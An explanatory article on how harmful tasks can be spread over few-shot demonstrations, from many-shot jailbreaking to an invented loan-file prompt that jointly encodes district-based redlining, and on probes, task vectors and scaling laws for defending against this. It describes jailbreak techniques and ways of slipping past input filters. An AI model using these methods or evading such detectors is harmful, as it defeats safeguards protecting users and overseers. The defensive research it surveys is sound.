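# Defending language models against harmful patterns spread across few-shot demonstrations

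## What does it mean for examples in a prompt to specify a harmful task together?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. One way to give it a new task is to put a few worked examples in the prompt, the text it receives, and leave the last one unfinished. The model then completes that example in the same way as the others. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it does not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. It also works for tasks that the model's developer has tried to prevent. A prompt can contain examples of an assistant giving harmful answers, or examples that look harmless individually but together specify a harmful rule. The second kind of prompt is difficult for any defence that judges each example separately.

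### Basic terms

A token is a small piece of text, which can be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. UVA RC's *Terminology*, a glossary from the University of Virginia's research computing group, gives this definition and equates 100 tokens with roughly 75 words. The context window is all the text that a model can draw on while it writes, including its own reply. Anthropic's *Context windows*, documentation from the company that makes the Claude models, calls it a "working memory". At the start of 2023 a window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the specification page of a 2026 model, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens. Google's *Long context* equates a million tokens with eight English novels of average length, so a window of that size can hold a great many examples.

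A demonstration, or shot, is one worked example, usually a request paired with a reply. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) uses the standard layout of *k* input-output pairs followed by a new input with no output. The prompt doesn't describe the task, but after "cat → CAT" and a few similar pairs, the model writes the next word in capitals. With five pairs, Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, got at least 96% of the answers right on each of eight simple tasks.

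Chat models use special tokens to mark the role each piece of text comes from, which can be the system (the developer's instructions), the assistant (the model itself) or the user (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025, *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*). Developers train the model on conversations in this format to be helpful and to decline harmful requests. Training it to decline is called safety training, and a reply that declines is called a refusal. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) judge current safety training methods too weak to be sufficient protection on their own, and their employer, Google DeepMind, also runs detectors on what users send.

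Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, and it depends on the judge. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a study of Anthropic's safeguards, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) counted an answer as harmful if it earned at least half the rubric score of an answer from an unguarded model. Compliance rate is a looser measure because it counts even useless answers as compliance. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) compute it as one minus the share of refusals, using a separate model to identify refusals.

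The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a detector flags, and small differences in it matter at scale. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier one. Per million exchanges, that is 500 flags instead of 3,800. Nearly all of that traffic is presumably harmless, so most of the flags would affect people who had done nothing wrong.

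### Three ways to spread a harmful task over examples

In the simplest case, case (a), every demonstration is openly harmful. This is ordinary many-shot jailbreaking. The attacker writes a long fake dialogue in which an assistant readily answers harmful requests, and puts the real request at the end. Anthropic tested up to 256 such exchanges and found that a safety-trained model still refuses after a handful but becomes likely to answer after a very large number. The attacker adds demonstrations to influence the model rather than to hide the harm, so a per-example filter, which scores each demonstration without seeing the others, has a fair chance of catching the harmful request and compliant reply in any one of them.

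In case (b), each demonstration is slightly suspicious, but none is bad enough to block. For example, a set of sales emails might each be slightly misleading, with one rounding a figure up and another leaving out a fee. Dai and Patel draw on a Bayesian account of in-context learning, in which examples accumulate as evidence about what is going on in the context. A defender can combine evidence in the same way. Suppose each email is 1.5 times as likely to come from somebody teaching deception as from an honest seller. If the emails are independent, the ratios multiply, and twenty of them give 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to one. A filter that blocks single emails at ten to one lets all twenty through, but a filter that keeps a running total does not, and keeping that total takes little compute.

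In case (c), no single example raises even a small suspicion. Suppose a bank uses a language model to help decide loan applications, and the prompt contains the files of 20 past applicants. Each file gives the applicant's income, existing debts, requested loan amount and home district, followed by the loan officer's decision and a short reason. The officer declined all ten applicants from Northgate and approved all ten from Riverside, though their incomes and debts were comparable. Every file is borderline, so a cautious officer could decline it and a generous one could approve it. Most people in Northgate belong to an ethnic minority, and most people in Riverside do not. The prompt ends with a 21st file, from Northgate, with the decision left blank.

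No line in that prompt mentions a rule about districts. Any one decision, read alone, is about as likely to come from a fair lender as from a biased one, so adding up the evidence from each decision would not reveal the bias. The rule "decline Northgate" appears only when one compares the two groups of ten. A jointly specified task is one that the demonstrations convey together but no single demonstration reveals.

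Bank examiners have long dealt with the human version. OCC's *Fair Lending* (2023), the handbook of the US agency that supervises national banks, separates overt evidence of discrimination, such as a loan officer's open statement, from comparative evidence, meaning differences in treatment that legitimate factors do not fully explain. Redlining is unequal access to credit because of who lives in an area. It seldom leaves overt evidence, so examiners usually compare how a bank treats different areas. The handbook adds that unequal treatment is likelier among applicants who are neither clearly qualified nor clearly unqualified, which is exactly where the 20 invented files sit. (In July 2025 the agency struck out a separate doctrine, on neutral policies with unequal effects. The loan example does not depend on it, since the officer treats comparable applicants differently.)

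The comparison has to be careful. If all ten Northgate houses stood on a flood plain and the bank lent against each house's value, the same split might be innocent, but a detector that flags every sharp difference between groups would flag that prompt too.

There is decent evidence that models pick up rules from the make-up of a set, at least weaker ones than the Northgate rule. *DecodingTrust* (2023) found that more demographically imbalanced demonstrations led GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to make more biased predictions, and that as few as 16 balanced ones could make the predictions fairer. *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (2024) similarly reports that, on every dataset and model tested, a larger share of positive examples for a group raised that group's selection rate (the share of its members who receive the favourable outcome). *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*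 (2026) describes its demonstration sets by two proportions, the share of examples from the disadvantaged group and the share with a favourable label. A filter that looks at one example at a time cannot compute either. These experiments measured shifts in rates, though, and a slight bias against a group is a weaker effect than declining everyone from Northgate.

An attacker would have a reason to prefer case (c). In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), researchers had one model search for instructions that would make a second model, acting as a mortgage underwriter, approve fewer applicants with Black-associated names while leaving approvals for White-associated names roughly unchanged. They looked for instructions that produce the bias implicitly, because an open request to discriminate may trigger a refusal. Their search changed the system prompt and used no demonstrations, but an attacker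 writing demonstrations would have the same reason to keep the task implicit.

A similar mismatch occurs when filtering training data. *TraceGuard* (2026), a paper on filtering image-caption pairs, points out that poisoning attacks work through the combined effect of the bad samples they plant in the data, while existing filters judge each pair separately.

Case (c) is easy to confuse with a related attack. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get past an input filter by scattering the pieces of a harmful request through harmless-looking text and having the model put them back together. A filter would recognise that request once the pieces were joined. The 20 loan files, however, contain no objectionable sentence even when read together, so a detector has to infer the rule behind them.

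### Three meanings of "inspecting one token"

Some defences work on units smaller than a demonstration, and here the phrase "inspecting one token" covers three quite different operations.

A filter can check a token's text or a score attached to it, such as how surprising the word is at that point. Neither reveals much in the loan prompt, because "Declined" and "Northgate" are ordinary words in a bank's files.

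A probe can read the activation at the token's position. While a model processes a prompt, each of its layers computes a vector, a list of numbers, for every token, and that vector is the activation. A mechanism called attention lets the vector at one position draw on the tokens before it. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold. The simplest probe in Cunningham and colleagues computes, at position *t*,

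score = σ(W · ψₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) + b),

where ψₜ stands for the activations at that position, W and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The important part is the bracket after ψₜ. The probe looks at one position, but what it finds there is a function of all the text up to that position. A probe at the end of the loan prompt therefore reads numbers that may reflect all 20 decisions, while a probe on the third decision cannot reflect the 17 that follow. "May" is needed because the model must actually have made the comparison and stored the result there in a form that a small classifier can use.

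A researcher or a defender can also edit the activation during a run to see whether the model's behaviour changes, which is called an intervention. Cheng and Zhang tried both reading and editing on the same small model. Their probes identified the task correctly every time from the activation at the last token of the demonstrations. Yet when they replaced that one activation with its counterpart from a different task, the model never switched to the other task, whichever of the 28 layers they edited. Replacing the activations at all the demonstrations' output tokens together switched 94% of answers for one well-matched pair of tasks, and 16.7% on average over 56 pairs. All of the tasks were harmless, and several were clear from a single example, such as "cat → CAT", so the perfect probe score doesn't prove that one position would reveal the Northgate rule.

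A probe at a single well-chosen position might find the loan rule even if a filter on token text misses it. The defender can then block the request or pass it to a human, but cannot assume that changing the activation at that position will stop the model from following the rule. Cheng and Zhang's failed edits are evidence against repair at one position, but not against detection at one position.

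### Who writes the examples, and what the defender sees

A threat model states who the attacker is and what each side can see and do. The simplest attacker is the user, who writes the whole message and can fill it with invented exchanges.

The attacker could also be a third party whose text ends up in somebody else's prompt. This matters most for agents, models that act through tools such as a web browser. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) distinguishes two such attackers. One controls outside content that an agent reads while it works, such as a web page, a downloaded document or a bug report. The other builds a component that the agent uses, such as a tool or plugin. In the loan example, the third party could be whoever supplies the archive of past decisions.

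Whether planted text acts as a set of demonstrations can depend on how the prompt presents it. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models the same eight pieces of harmful advice either as an assistant's past replies or as documents to consult, then asked about unrelated matters. On a Gemini model, the past replies produced more misaligned answers than the documents did, by 30.0 percentage points for risky financial advice and 31.6 for extreme sports. With documents, the rate stayed below 1%, but when the prompt also asked the model to continue in the style of the financial documents, the rate rose from zero to 68%. Several other models showed no gap between the two framings. The study measured spillover onto unrelated questions, not compliance with harmful requests, so the numbers may not transfer. Still, the results suggest that a third party who can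 only plant a document is in a weaker position than a user, unless the application itself presents the document as behaviour to copy, for example by pasting in old loan files under the heading "examples of past decisions".

Among defenders, the company that hosts the model is in the best position because it sees the full prompt, sees the reply as the model writes it, and can read the activations. It can also strip role markers out of a user's text, as Ackerman and Panickssery describe, but an attacker can respond by inventing new markers, which make it harder to find where one demonstration stops and the next begins. A firm that rents access to another company's model usually has only the text. Neither company can see why the prompt's author chose these examples, or whether the Northgate and Riverside applicants were comparable in ways that the files leave out.

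The defender cannot simply forbid long lists of examples, because honest users need them. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) found that performance on many classification datasets with many possible labels kept improving with thousands of demonstrations. Google suggests that developers try many examples when a model is not yet good enough at their task, and describes a Gemini model that learned to translate into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, from a grammar, a dictionary and about 400 parallel sentences in the prompt. Anthropic concedes that a shorter context window would be the simplest way to rule out many-shot jailbreaking, but rejects it because users would lose the benefit of long inputs. The defender also can't identify an attack by where the examples appear, because people teaching a model a task normally put them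 in the user's message, where an attacker also puts a fake dialogue.

In case (c) there may be no attacker. A bank that wants consistent decisions could paste in 20 of its own past files without noticing how they divide by district. Its prompt would be identical to an attacker's and would contain the same rule.

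## Where in the model is a task learned from examples held?

If a model follows the rule "decline Northgate", its activations must at some point carry the result of comparing the two groups of loan files. A probe has to read the activations that hold this result, and an intervention has to change them. Researchers have looked for such activations using harmless toy tasks, such as capitalising a word or naming a country's capital. Their findings seem to conflict, mostly because they edited different tokens. Some changed the task by editing a single activation, while others edited single activations at every layer and changed nothing.

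### What a model takes from its examples

In 2022 it was unclear whether models used the pairing of inputs and answers in a prompt. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave six language models 16 labelled examples at a time, for tasks such as judging sentiment or detecting hate speech. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label directly. On this evidence, examples mainly show a model what kind of text to expect, which answers are possible and how to lay them out.

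The models could probably do these tasks already, and a model that recognises a sentiment task doesn't need correct labels to perform it. Training wouldn't supply the Northgate rule in the same way. That rule consists entirely of which district goes with which decision, so a model would have to learn it from the labels, and case (c) could still be a threat.

Later work tested the pairing by reversing the labels, so that positive reviews carried the label "negative". A model that follows reversed labels scores worse than guessing against the correct labels. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) found that larger models followed the reversed labels, while GPT-3 models only fell to the level of guessing. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) likewise reports that reversing labels usually made performance significantly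 worse. Small models seem unable to override the ordinary meanings of the label words, as *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues. The loan prompt is easier in this respect, since "approved" and "declined" keep their ordinary meanings.

### One vector at the last token

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that a model compresses the examples into one activation and then applies it to the new input. Write S for the set of demonstrations, x for the new input and T([S, x]) for the model's answer. Their claim is that

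T([S, x]) ≈ f(x; θ(S)),

where θ(S) is a single vector computed from the demonstrations, called the task vector, and f is the same model run on the new input alone with θ(S) inserted. On the right-hand side the examples can affect the answer only through that vector.

They tested this with prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". They took the activation at the final arrow in a middle layer, using a dummy word in place of "Corn" so that the activation could not contain the answer. Then they used it to replace the activation at the arrow in a prompt that had no examples. Across 18 tasks and seven models, this kept 80 to 90% of the accuracy that the models reached with the full set of examples. With neither the examples nor the replacement, the models got 10 to 20% right.

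Hendel and colleagues also tried a harder case than a prompt with no examples. They left a full set of demonstrations for one task in the prompt and inserted the vector for a conflicting task at the final token. This single edit largely overrode the demonstrations. When the demonstrations showed the past tense and the vector was for "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, it followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time.

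Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced where such a vector comes from. Each layer of a model contains a number of attention heads, units that move information from some tokens to others. Todd and colleagues ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, which demonstrate no task. They then replaced the output of one head at a time with its average output on correct prompts, and measured how much more probable the right answer became. In GPT-J, a model with 448 heads, they kept the ten with the largest effect. The function vector for a task t is the sum of those heads' average outputs:

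v_t = Σ ā_t, summed over the selected heads.

Adding v_t at the last token, about a third of the way up the network, raised GPT-J's accuracy from 39.1% to 90.8% on shuffled prompts and from 5.5% to 57.5% on prompts with no examples. For Llama 2 70B, accuracy without examples rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only inputs the model answers correctly when given ten good examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. The selected heads draw mostly on the answers in the demonstrations and much less on the inputs.

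### How separate examples become one vector

The model has to assemble a single vector at the end of the prompt from examples spread over many tokens. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) describes two steps in Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model. The lower layers first build a representation of each example that takes into account the examples before it, and the model then combines these representations. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the resulting vector is a weighted sum of the demonstrations.

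Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, tested the weighted-sum idea on function vectors, mostly in the same Gemma model. For each example, they blocked the last token's attention to all the other examples and recorded the resulting vector. A weighted sum of these partial vectors closely matched the full function vector, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 would mean the same direction). When they inserted this sum into prompts with no examples, it produced most of the full vector's effect.

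It may seem that a sum of separate contributions could never hold a jointly specified task. It can, and the simplest theoretical model of in-context learning, which Wang and colleagues discuss, shows how. In that model the prediction for a new input is

ŷ = η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_new),

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the input and answer of example i, and η is a constant. Code the district as −1 for Northgate and +1 for Riverside, and the decision as −1 for declined and +1 for approved. In each of the 20 loan files the product of the two is +1, so the products add up to 20. A new applicant from Northgate then gets 20η × (−1), a firm "declined". Had the officer ignored the district, about half the products would be −1 and the total would be close to zero. Each term is innocuous, but the sum contains the rule, because each term records which district went with which decision. A running total of suspicion scores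 discards exactly that information.

Wang and colleagues found that, in real models, the heads that build the function vector attend more to examples that make the task clear, whereas the formula weights examples by similarity to the new input. In some of their prompts, most examples fitted two tasks and only a few showed which one applied. On one such task with ten examples, the three clear ones received 32% of the heads' attention when information could not pass between examples, and 61% when it could. All 20 files in the loan prompt are ambiguous, so a model that finds the rule must get it from the comparison itself.

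### What happens when one edits the examples

Cheng and Zhang edited the demonstrations instead of the end of the prompt. They used five demonstrations for each of eight tasks: capitalising a word, giving its first letter, repeating it, counting its letters, doubling a number, classifying sentiment, giving an antonym and continuing an alternating pattern.

The probe averages the activations for each task and assigns a new activation to the task with the nearest average. From layer 4 upwards, it classified every activation correctly at the last demonstration token and at the separator after it. At the first token of the new input, its accuracy climbed from 12.5%, which is chance for eight tasks, to 83.3% at layer 12. At the last demonstration token, the probe already scored 75% in the first layer, where the model has done little processing. Much of that score may reflect how the last answer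 looks, for instance that it is a number or in capitals.

For the interventions, they took average activations from ten prompts of a source task and pasted them into prompts for a different, target task. If the output was then correct for the source task, they counted it as a transfer. A single pasted activation never produced a transfer, and wiping the one at the last demonstration token, by setting it to zero or to random numbers at layer 14, left the model's accuracy at 100%, so the model evidently had the information elsewhere too. Pasting many activations at once worked much better on their best-studied pair, where the prompt demonstrates repeating a word and the edit should make the model capitalise it:

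| Activations replaced at layer 8 | Answers that switched to capitalising |
| --- | --- |
| All demonstration tokens | 96% |
| Answers in all demonstrations | 94% |
| Inputs in all demonstrations | 0% |
| Last demonstration only | 0% |

Switching the output seemed to require replacing a threshold number of answer tokens. On average over three pairs that transfer well, replacing one to seven tokens switched 0 to 1% of outputs, replacing ten switched 10%, and replacing all of them, about 19, switched 90%. The switch rate also depended on the layer. For the pair in the table, it was 15% at layer 4, 96% at layer 8, 30% at layer 12 and 10% at layer 16. Cheng and Zhang repeated the capitalising test on three other models and found the best layer about 30% of the way up in each. The switch rate was 90% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 60% for Llama-3.2-1B and 40% for Gemma-2-2B.

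Cheng and Zhang then tested what information the answer tokens carry. Capitalising a word and capitalising it with a full stop added are nearly the same operation, but activations from the first never transferred to the second. Activations also did not transfer between counting letters with a digit ("5") and with a word ("five"). They did transfer 90% of the time between repeating a word with a comma between the copies and repeating it without one. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the model stores an output template, the shape of the replies, across the answer tokens rather than an abstract rule. The template is more than the label words, since activations from sentiment prompts using "positive" and "negative" transferred to prompts using "good" and "bad" every time, and 95% of the time in the other direction.

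### How much of this holds up

The biggest gap in Cheng and Zhang's study is the choice of positions. They tested single edits at the last demonstration token, the separator and the first token of the new input, but apparently never at the last token of the whole prompt, where Hendel and colleagues and Todd and colleagues made their edits. So the title's claim that single-position intervention fails is too broad, and the earlier result with competing demonstrations in the prompt directly contradicts it.

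Cheng and Zhang suggest instead that function vectors worked in earlier studies because averaging over many prompts collects the distributed information. That is unlikely to be the main reason, because their own failed edits also used averages, over ten prompts, and Wang and colleagues obtained working vectors from single prompts.

Their noise test has a similar weakness. Adding strong random noise at the first token of the new input ruined 53 to 100% of answers in layers 0 to 14, and at most 7% from layer 16 on. Noise at the last demonstration token had no effect. They take this to mean that the position of the new input is necessary for the task. But the new input's first token is also part of the word that the model has to capitalise or count. Noise that destroys the word will make the model fail even if it has learned the task.

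Transfer scores can also be hard to interpret. One of the perfect scores comes from pasting the capitalising task into prompts about doubling numbers. Capitalising "17" leaves it unchanged, so a model that merely stopped doubling and copied its input would count as having switched to capitalising. The 0% score in the other direction isn't informative either, because doubling "cat" has no right answer. Hendel and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing pairs of tasks that accept the same inputs.

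This makes the overall average hard to interpret. Cheng and Zhang report an average of 16.7% with all demonstration tokens replaced, but the entries in their full matrix average 12.3%. Only seven of the 56 pairs reach 50%, and some of the others could never have succeeded. The best-studied pair is not typical, but it is sound, because both tasks apply to any word and the two correct outputs differ.

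The template account does not easily explain the rest of the matrix. Letter-counting transferred perfectly to capitalising prompts, although the answers "5" and "CAT" look nothing alike, but it did not transfer at all between versions answered with "5" and "five". Cheng and Zhang write that matching token counts drive transfer, because repeating a word twice carried over to another task only when that task also called for two copies. Elsewhere they report that token counts do not explain transfer, since the correlation is weak and some pairs with equal counts never transfer. These observations may both be correct, but then matching token counts are at most a condition for transfer in some tasks, and "compatible template" mostly restates which pairs transferred.

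The evidence for thresholds is also weak. Nothing transferred with one to three source demonstrations, while 93% did with five, which the paper presents as evidence that the task needs a critical mass of examples. But a source prompt with three demonstrations also supplies fewer activations to paste over a prompt with five, and the remaining original answers could have blocked the switch. Another test counts against this explanation, because transfer stayed at about a third when the target prompt grew from one demonstration to eight, even though five source demonstrations can't cover eight. Pasting the activations in scrambled order still switched 55% of outputs for the best pair, although a sentence in the main text gives this figure as zero.

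It appears well supported that editing one demonstration token doesn't change which task the model performs, and that editing all the answer tokens sometimes does. The evidence comes from models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, often with only ten test inputs per pair, and from tasks that no developer trains a model to refuse.

### A task can be readable long before it is in use

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, offer a good explanation for why the single edits failed. They used Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and repeated the main tests on Qwen3 models. Their prompts mark each input with "Q:" and each answer with "A:". They compared two properties of the activations at these marker tokens: whether a simple classifier can identify which of 14 tasks the prompt demonstrates, and whether pasting the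 activation into a prompt without examples makes the model perform the task.

After one complete example, the classifier was almost always right at every kind of marker token. Its accuracy stayed high on nine list-editing tasks that use the same words, so it was not relying on vocabulary alone. Pasting, however, worked almost only with activations from the colon right before the answer. For most tasks, activations from the other markers restored almost nothing. Li and colleagues call the representation at that colon "just-in-time" because the model builds it when it is about to answer. It then fades, and the model builds it again for the next answer. The tokens where Cheng and Zhang made their single edits would mostly have carried a signal that a classifier can read, but not the one the model uses to perform the task.

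The usable representation improves with evidence, as vectors taken after more examples restored more accuracy, roughly in step with the model's own improvement. Two counting tasks, one of which asks how many of three listed words are colours, were exceptions in all three Gemma models. The models got better at these tasks with more examples, but even after 32 examples the vector recovered less than half of the models' accuracy. Li and colleagues suspect that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, which a single vector at one layer doesn't capture.

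The vector from the colon produced only the first part of longer answers that combined two or three unrelated subtasks, such as an antonym followed by a French translation. The models formed the representation of each later part at the comma before it. Pasting in activations from the matching commas restored 20 to 46% of the answers right after them, while the colon's vector restored less than 1% of those answers. Even a successful edit may therefore control only the next few words of a reply.

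### Rules that need several examples

For most of the tasks so far, a single example is nearly enough to identify the task. In *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied tasks closer to the loan rule. In the main one, the model sees strings of letters, each labelled 1 if it has more than five characters and 0 otherwise. The example "cat is 0" fits many rules, and a model can find the cut-off only by comparing examples, so this is a jointly specified task, though a harmless one.

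For a familiar task such as naming capitals, copying the last-token vector into a prompt with no examples restored normal performance when the vector came from three or more demonstrations. For the string rule, it left the model near chance. Zheng and colleagues had more success copying the activations at each demonstration's answer, which they call local task vectors, into a prompt with different strings and random labels. Performance improved as they copied more of them. In familiar tasks, the local vectors converge into a single vector in later layers, but for the string rule they apparently stay separate.

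The comparison isn't quite fair to the last-token vector, which was inserted into a prompt with no examples, while the local vectors were inserted into one that already displayed the labels 0 and 1 in the right layout. Min and colleagues showed how much labels and layout contribute on their own, and Zheng and colleagues note that the failed edits often produced words that were not labels. So part of the gap may come from the missing format rather than a missing rule.

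If the pattern does hold for the loan prompt, a detector that reads the last token could miss the rule. A model could compare the new applicant with the 20 earlier files and reach "declined" without ever assembling the rule "decline Northgate" in one place. The last activation would then contain a decision on this applicant, and "declined" is a normal decision. Zheng and colleagues measured whether the last vector could transplant the rule, but not whether a probe could read the rule from it. Li and colleagues' counting tasks show that these results can differ, because the classifier recognised tasks that the vector could not restore.

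The models kept performing well at naming capitals until Zheng and colleagues had erased the activations at every answer, but accuracy on the string rule fell gradually as the researchers erased more of them. This is mildly encouraging for a defender, because a rule that depends on comparison may weaken with each example the defender neutralises. But a defender who neutralises five of the 20 loan files still leaves 15 that all follow the rule.

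### What a defender can do with a readable task

Changing a model's activations can also work where reading them fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) added function vectors to six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 12 tasks. It also used the logit lens, which applies a model's own output step to its intermediate layers to check whether the right answer can already be read there. With success defined as accuracy above 10%, the vector worked and the lens failed in 10 of the 72 combinations of model and task, and the reverse happened in only three. A small neural network trained to read out the answer succeeded in five of those 10.

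This is consistent with the probes' perfect accuracy, because the lens decodes the answer while the probes decode the task. If a simple readout finds nothing in an activation, that is weak evidence that the activation has no influence. A perfect readout is also weak evidence that changing the activation will help a defender.

To do more than block the request, a defender would have to edit more than the one demonstration token that a probe reads. Changing nearly all the answer tokens might work, but only in a narrow band of layers. A defender who knows where all the answers are could more easily delete those examples from the prompt.

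The last token before the reply is a more promising place for an edit, because Hendel and colleagues' edits there worked even with competing examples in the prompt. But their tasks had one-token answers, and a harmful reply can run to hundreds of tokens. The demonstrations remain in the context while the model writes, and Li and colleagues' comma results suggest that it can rebuild parts of the task as it goes, so the defender would probably have to repeat the edit throughout the reply.

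A defender who edits out the learned task also needs something to put in its place. In the experiments where an edit overrode the demonstrations, the researchers knew both tasks and swapped one for the other. A bank that wants the model to judge the 21st applicant fairly has no vector for "the same task without the district rule". To make one, it would need a set of fair decisions on comparable applicants, which it could put in the prompt instead.

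## How does harmful compliance grow with the number of examples?

Harmful compliance tends to grow with the number of harmful examples, just as models usually do better on harmless tasks when given more examples. Anthropic measured the growth in harmful compliance in 2024 with up to 256 examples and found that a simple formula described it. A second formula, which treats each example as a piece of evidence, fits about as well and shows more clearly what safety training changes.

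### From five examples to 256

Earlier researchers had tried this attack with a handful of examples. Anthropic extended it to hundreds, mostly against its own Claude 2.0, and ran three sets of tests. The first used requests for help with things such as fraud, disinformation and weapons. The second used yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, where the harmful answer expresses the trait. The third used innocent questions, where the harmful behaviour was to insult the user.

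The attack had no effect on Claude 2.0 with five examples but worked consistently with 256. With 205 examples, it succeeded on 61% of requests in the deception category. The share of harmful replies to dangerous requests was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. On the personality questions, about 128 examples were enough for the attack to work on all five models: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. A separate group within the research team, using its own code, tried the attack on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The attack had a higher success rate than any other in that benchmark.

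The percentages for the dangerous requests are effectively compliance rates, because the judge, Claude 2.0 itself, only separated refusals from potentially harmful replies. Its labels matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 test replies.

Both the number of examples and their range of topics mattered. When the final request was about deception and every example was about discrimination, the attack failed. Examples from all the categories except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. The model seems to learn something broader than a topic, perhaps that the assistant answers everything, and examples on a single topic are poor evidence for that. A defender therefore can't rely on finding demonstrations that resemble the final request.

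### The power law

Counting harmful replies works badly when they are rare. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 tries, a researcher who samples 500 replies will almost certainly see none. If ten examples make that answer a hundred times likelier, the researcher will probably still see none. Anthropic therefore also measured the negative log-likelihood of harmful replies written in advance. This is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the text, so it falls as the text becomes likelier and reaches zero when the text is certain.

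On all three sets of tests, the average followed a power law:

negative log-likelihood ≈ C · n^(−α) + K.

Here n is the number of examples, C sets the starting level, α sets how fast the examples take effect, and K is a floor that remains however many examples the attacker adds. If K is zero, the relation is a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes.

With the invented values C = 4, α = 0.5 and K = 0, the negative log-likelihood after 4 examples is 4/√4 = 2, a probability of e⁻², or about 14%. It falls to 0.5 (61%) with 64 examples and 0.25 (78%) with 256. Every fourfold increase halves the negative log-likelihood, so the attack keeps improving, but each extra example adds less than the one before.

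Lowering α or raising K helps a defender much more than raising C. Doubling C to 8 raises the number of examples needed for a 61% probability of harmful compliance from 64 to 256, which is only a minor obstacle for an attacker with a long context window. Halving α to 0.25 instead raises that number from 64 to 4,096. Raising K to 0.5 caps the probability at 61%, however many examples the attacker uses. In Anthropic's experiments, further safety training mostly raised C.

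The formula is easy to convert into probabilities for yes-or-no questions, but longer replies need more care because it describes the likelihood of one particular text. The prepared replies to deception requests had negative log-likelihoods of around 500, so the chance that the model would write any of them word for word is practically zero, even when it is quite likely to write some harmful reply. Small changes in these numbers still matter, since a fall from 510 to 500 makes the text about 22,000 times more likely. The formula also averages logarithms, so converting it gives a typical probability, which can be considerably lower than the average probability over many requests.

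Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had a larger α on the insult test, so they needed fewer examples to reach a given probability. Larger models are often better at learning from examples in general, and the attack exploits this ability. Changing the prompt's labels for the two speakers, for instance by translating them, altered C but had little effect on α. These changes appeared to make the attack slightly stronger, possibly because safety training had covered only the usual labels.

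### Why harmless tasks make the problem harder

Anthropic also found that the negative log-likelihood of the expected answers followed power laws on six harmless question-answering datasets, including trivia, logic and common sense. This suggests that a model continues a harmful pattern the same way it learns any other task from a prompt. If so, training that weakens its ability to continue harmful patterns will tend to weaken its ability to learn other tasks too, and someone who pastes in 400 parallel sentences to get a translation will get a worse one. As theoretical support, Anthropic shows that two different mechanisms for continuing patterns both produce power laws in a simplified model of attention.

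The argument isn't conclusive, because many unrelated processes follow power laws. Anthropic describes the result only as "some evidence" of a related mechanism. A defence also doesn't have to weaken in-context learning. A model could learn the pattern and still refuse the last request, or a separate detector could block the prompt. The shared power law mainly counts against defences that try to make the model worse at learning harmful patterns without changing anything else.

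### Examples as evidence

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived another formula by assuming that a model uses its examples to infer which task it is doing. Suppose there are only two candidates, a harmful assistant and a safe one. Safety training makes the harmful one very unlikely at the start. Each example then multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that example is from the harmful assistant than from the safe one:

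posterior odds = prior odds × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × … × ratioₙ.

A filter can use the same arithmetic to add up weak evidence of deception across a set of misleading sales emails. Here, the model itself adds up evidence from the examples, and the total influences its reply.

Suppose the prior odds in favour of the harmful assistant are one to a million and each example doubles them. After ten examples the odds are about one to a thousand, and the model still refuses almost every time. After 20 they are about even, since 2²⁰ is roughly 1.05 million. After 30 they are about a thousand to one.

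If each example doubles the odds of harmful compliance, an attacker needs only about ten more examples to offset a thousandfold reduction in the prior odds, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In tests with single requests, that reduction would look like an enormous improvement.

The probability of a harmful reply is then a weighted average,

p = w · P₊ + (1 − w) · P₋,

where w is the posterior probability of the harmful assistant, P₊ is the chance that it would give the harmful reply, and P₋ is the chance that the safe one would. Arora and colleagues also multiply the number of examples by a fitted efficiency factor, because some kinds of example are more informative than others.

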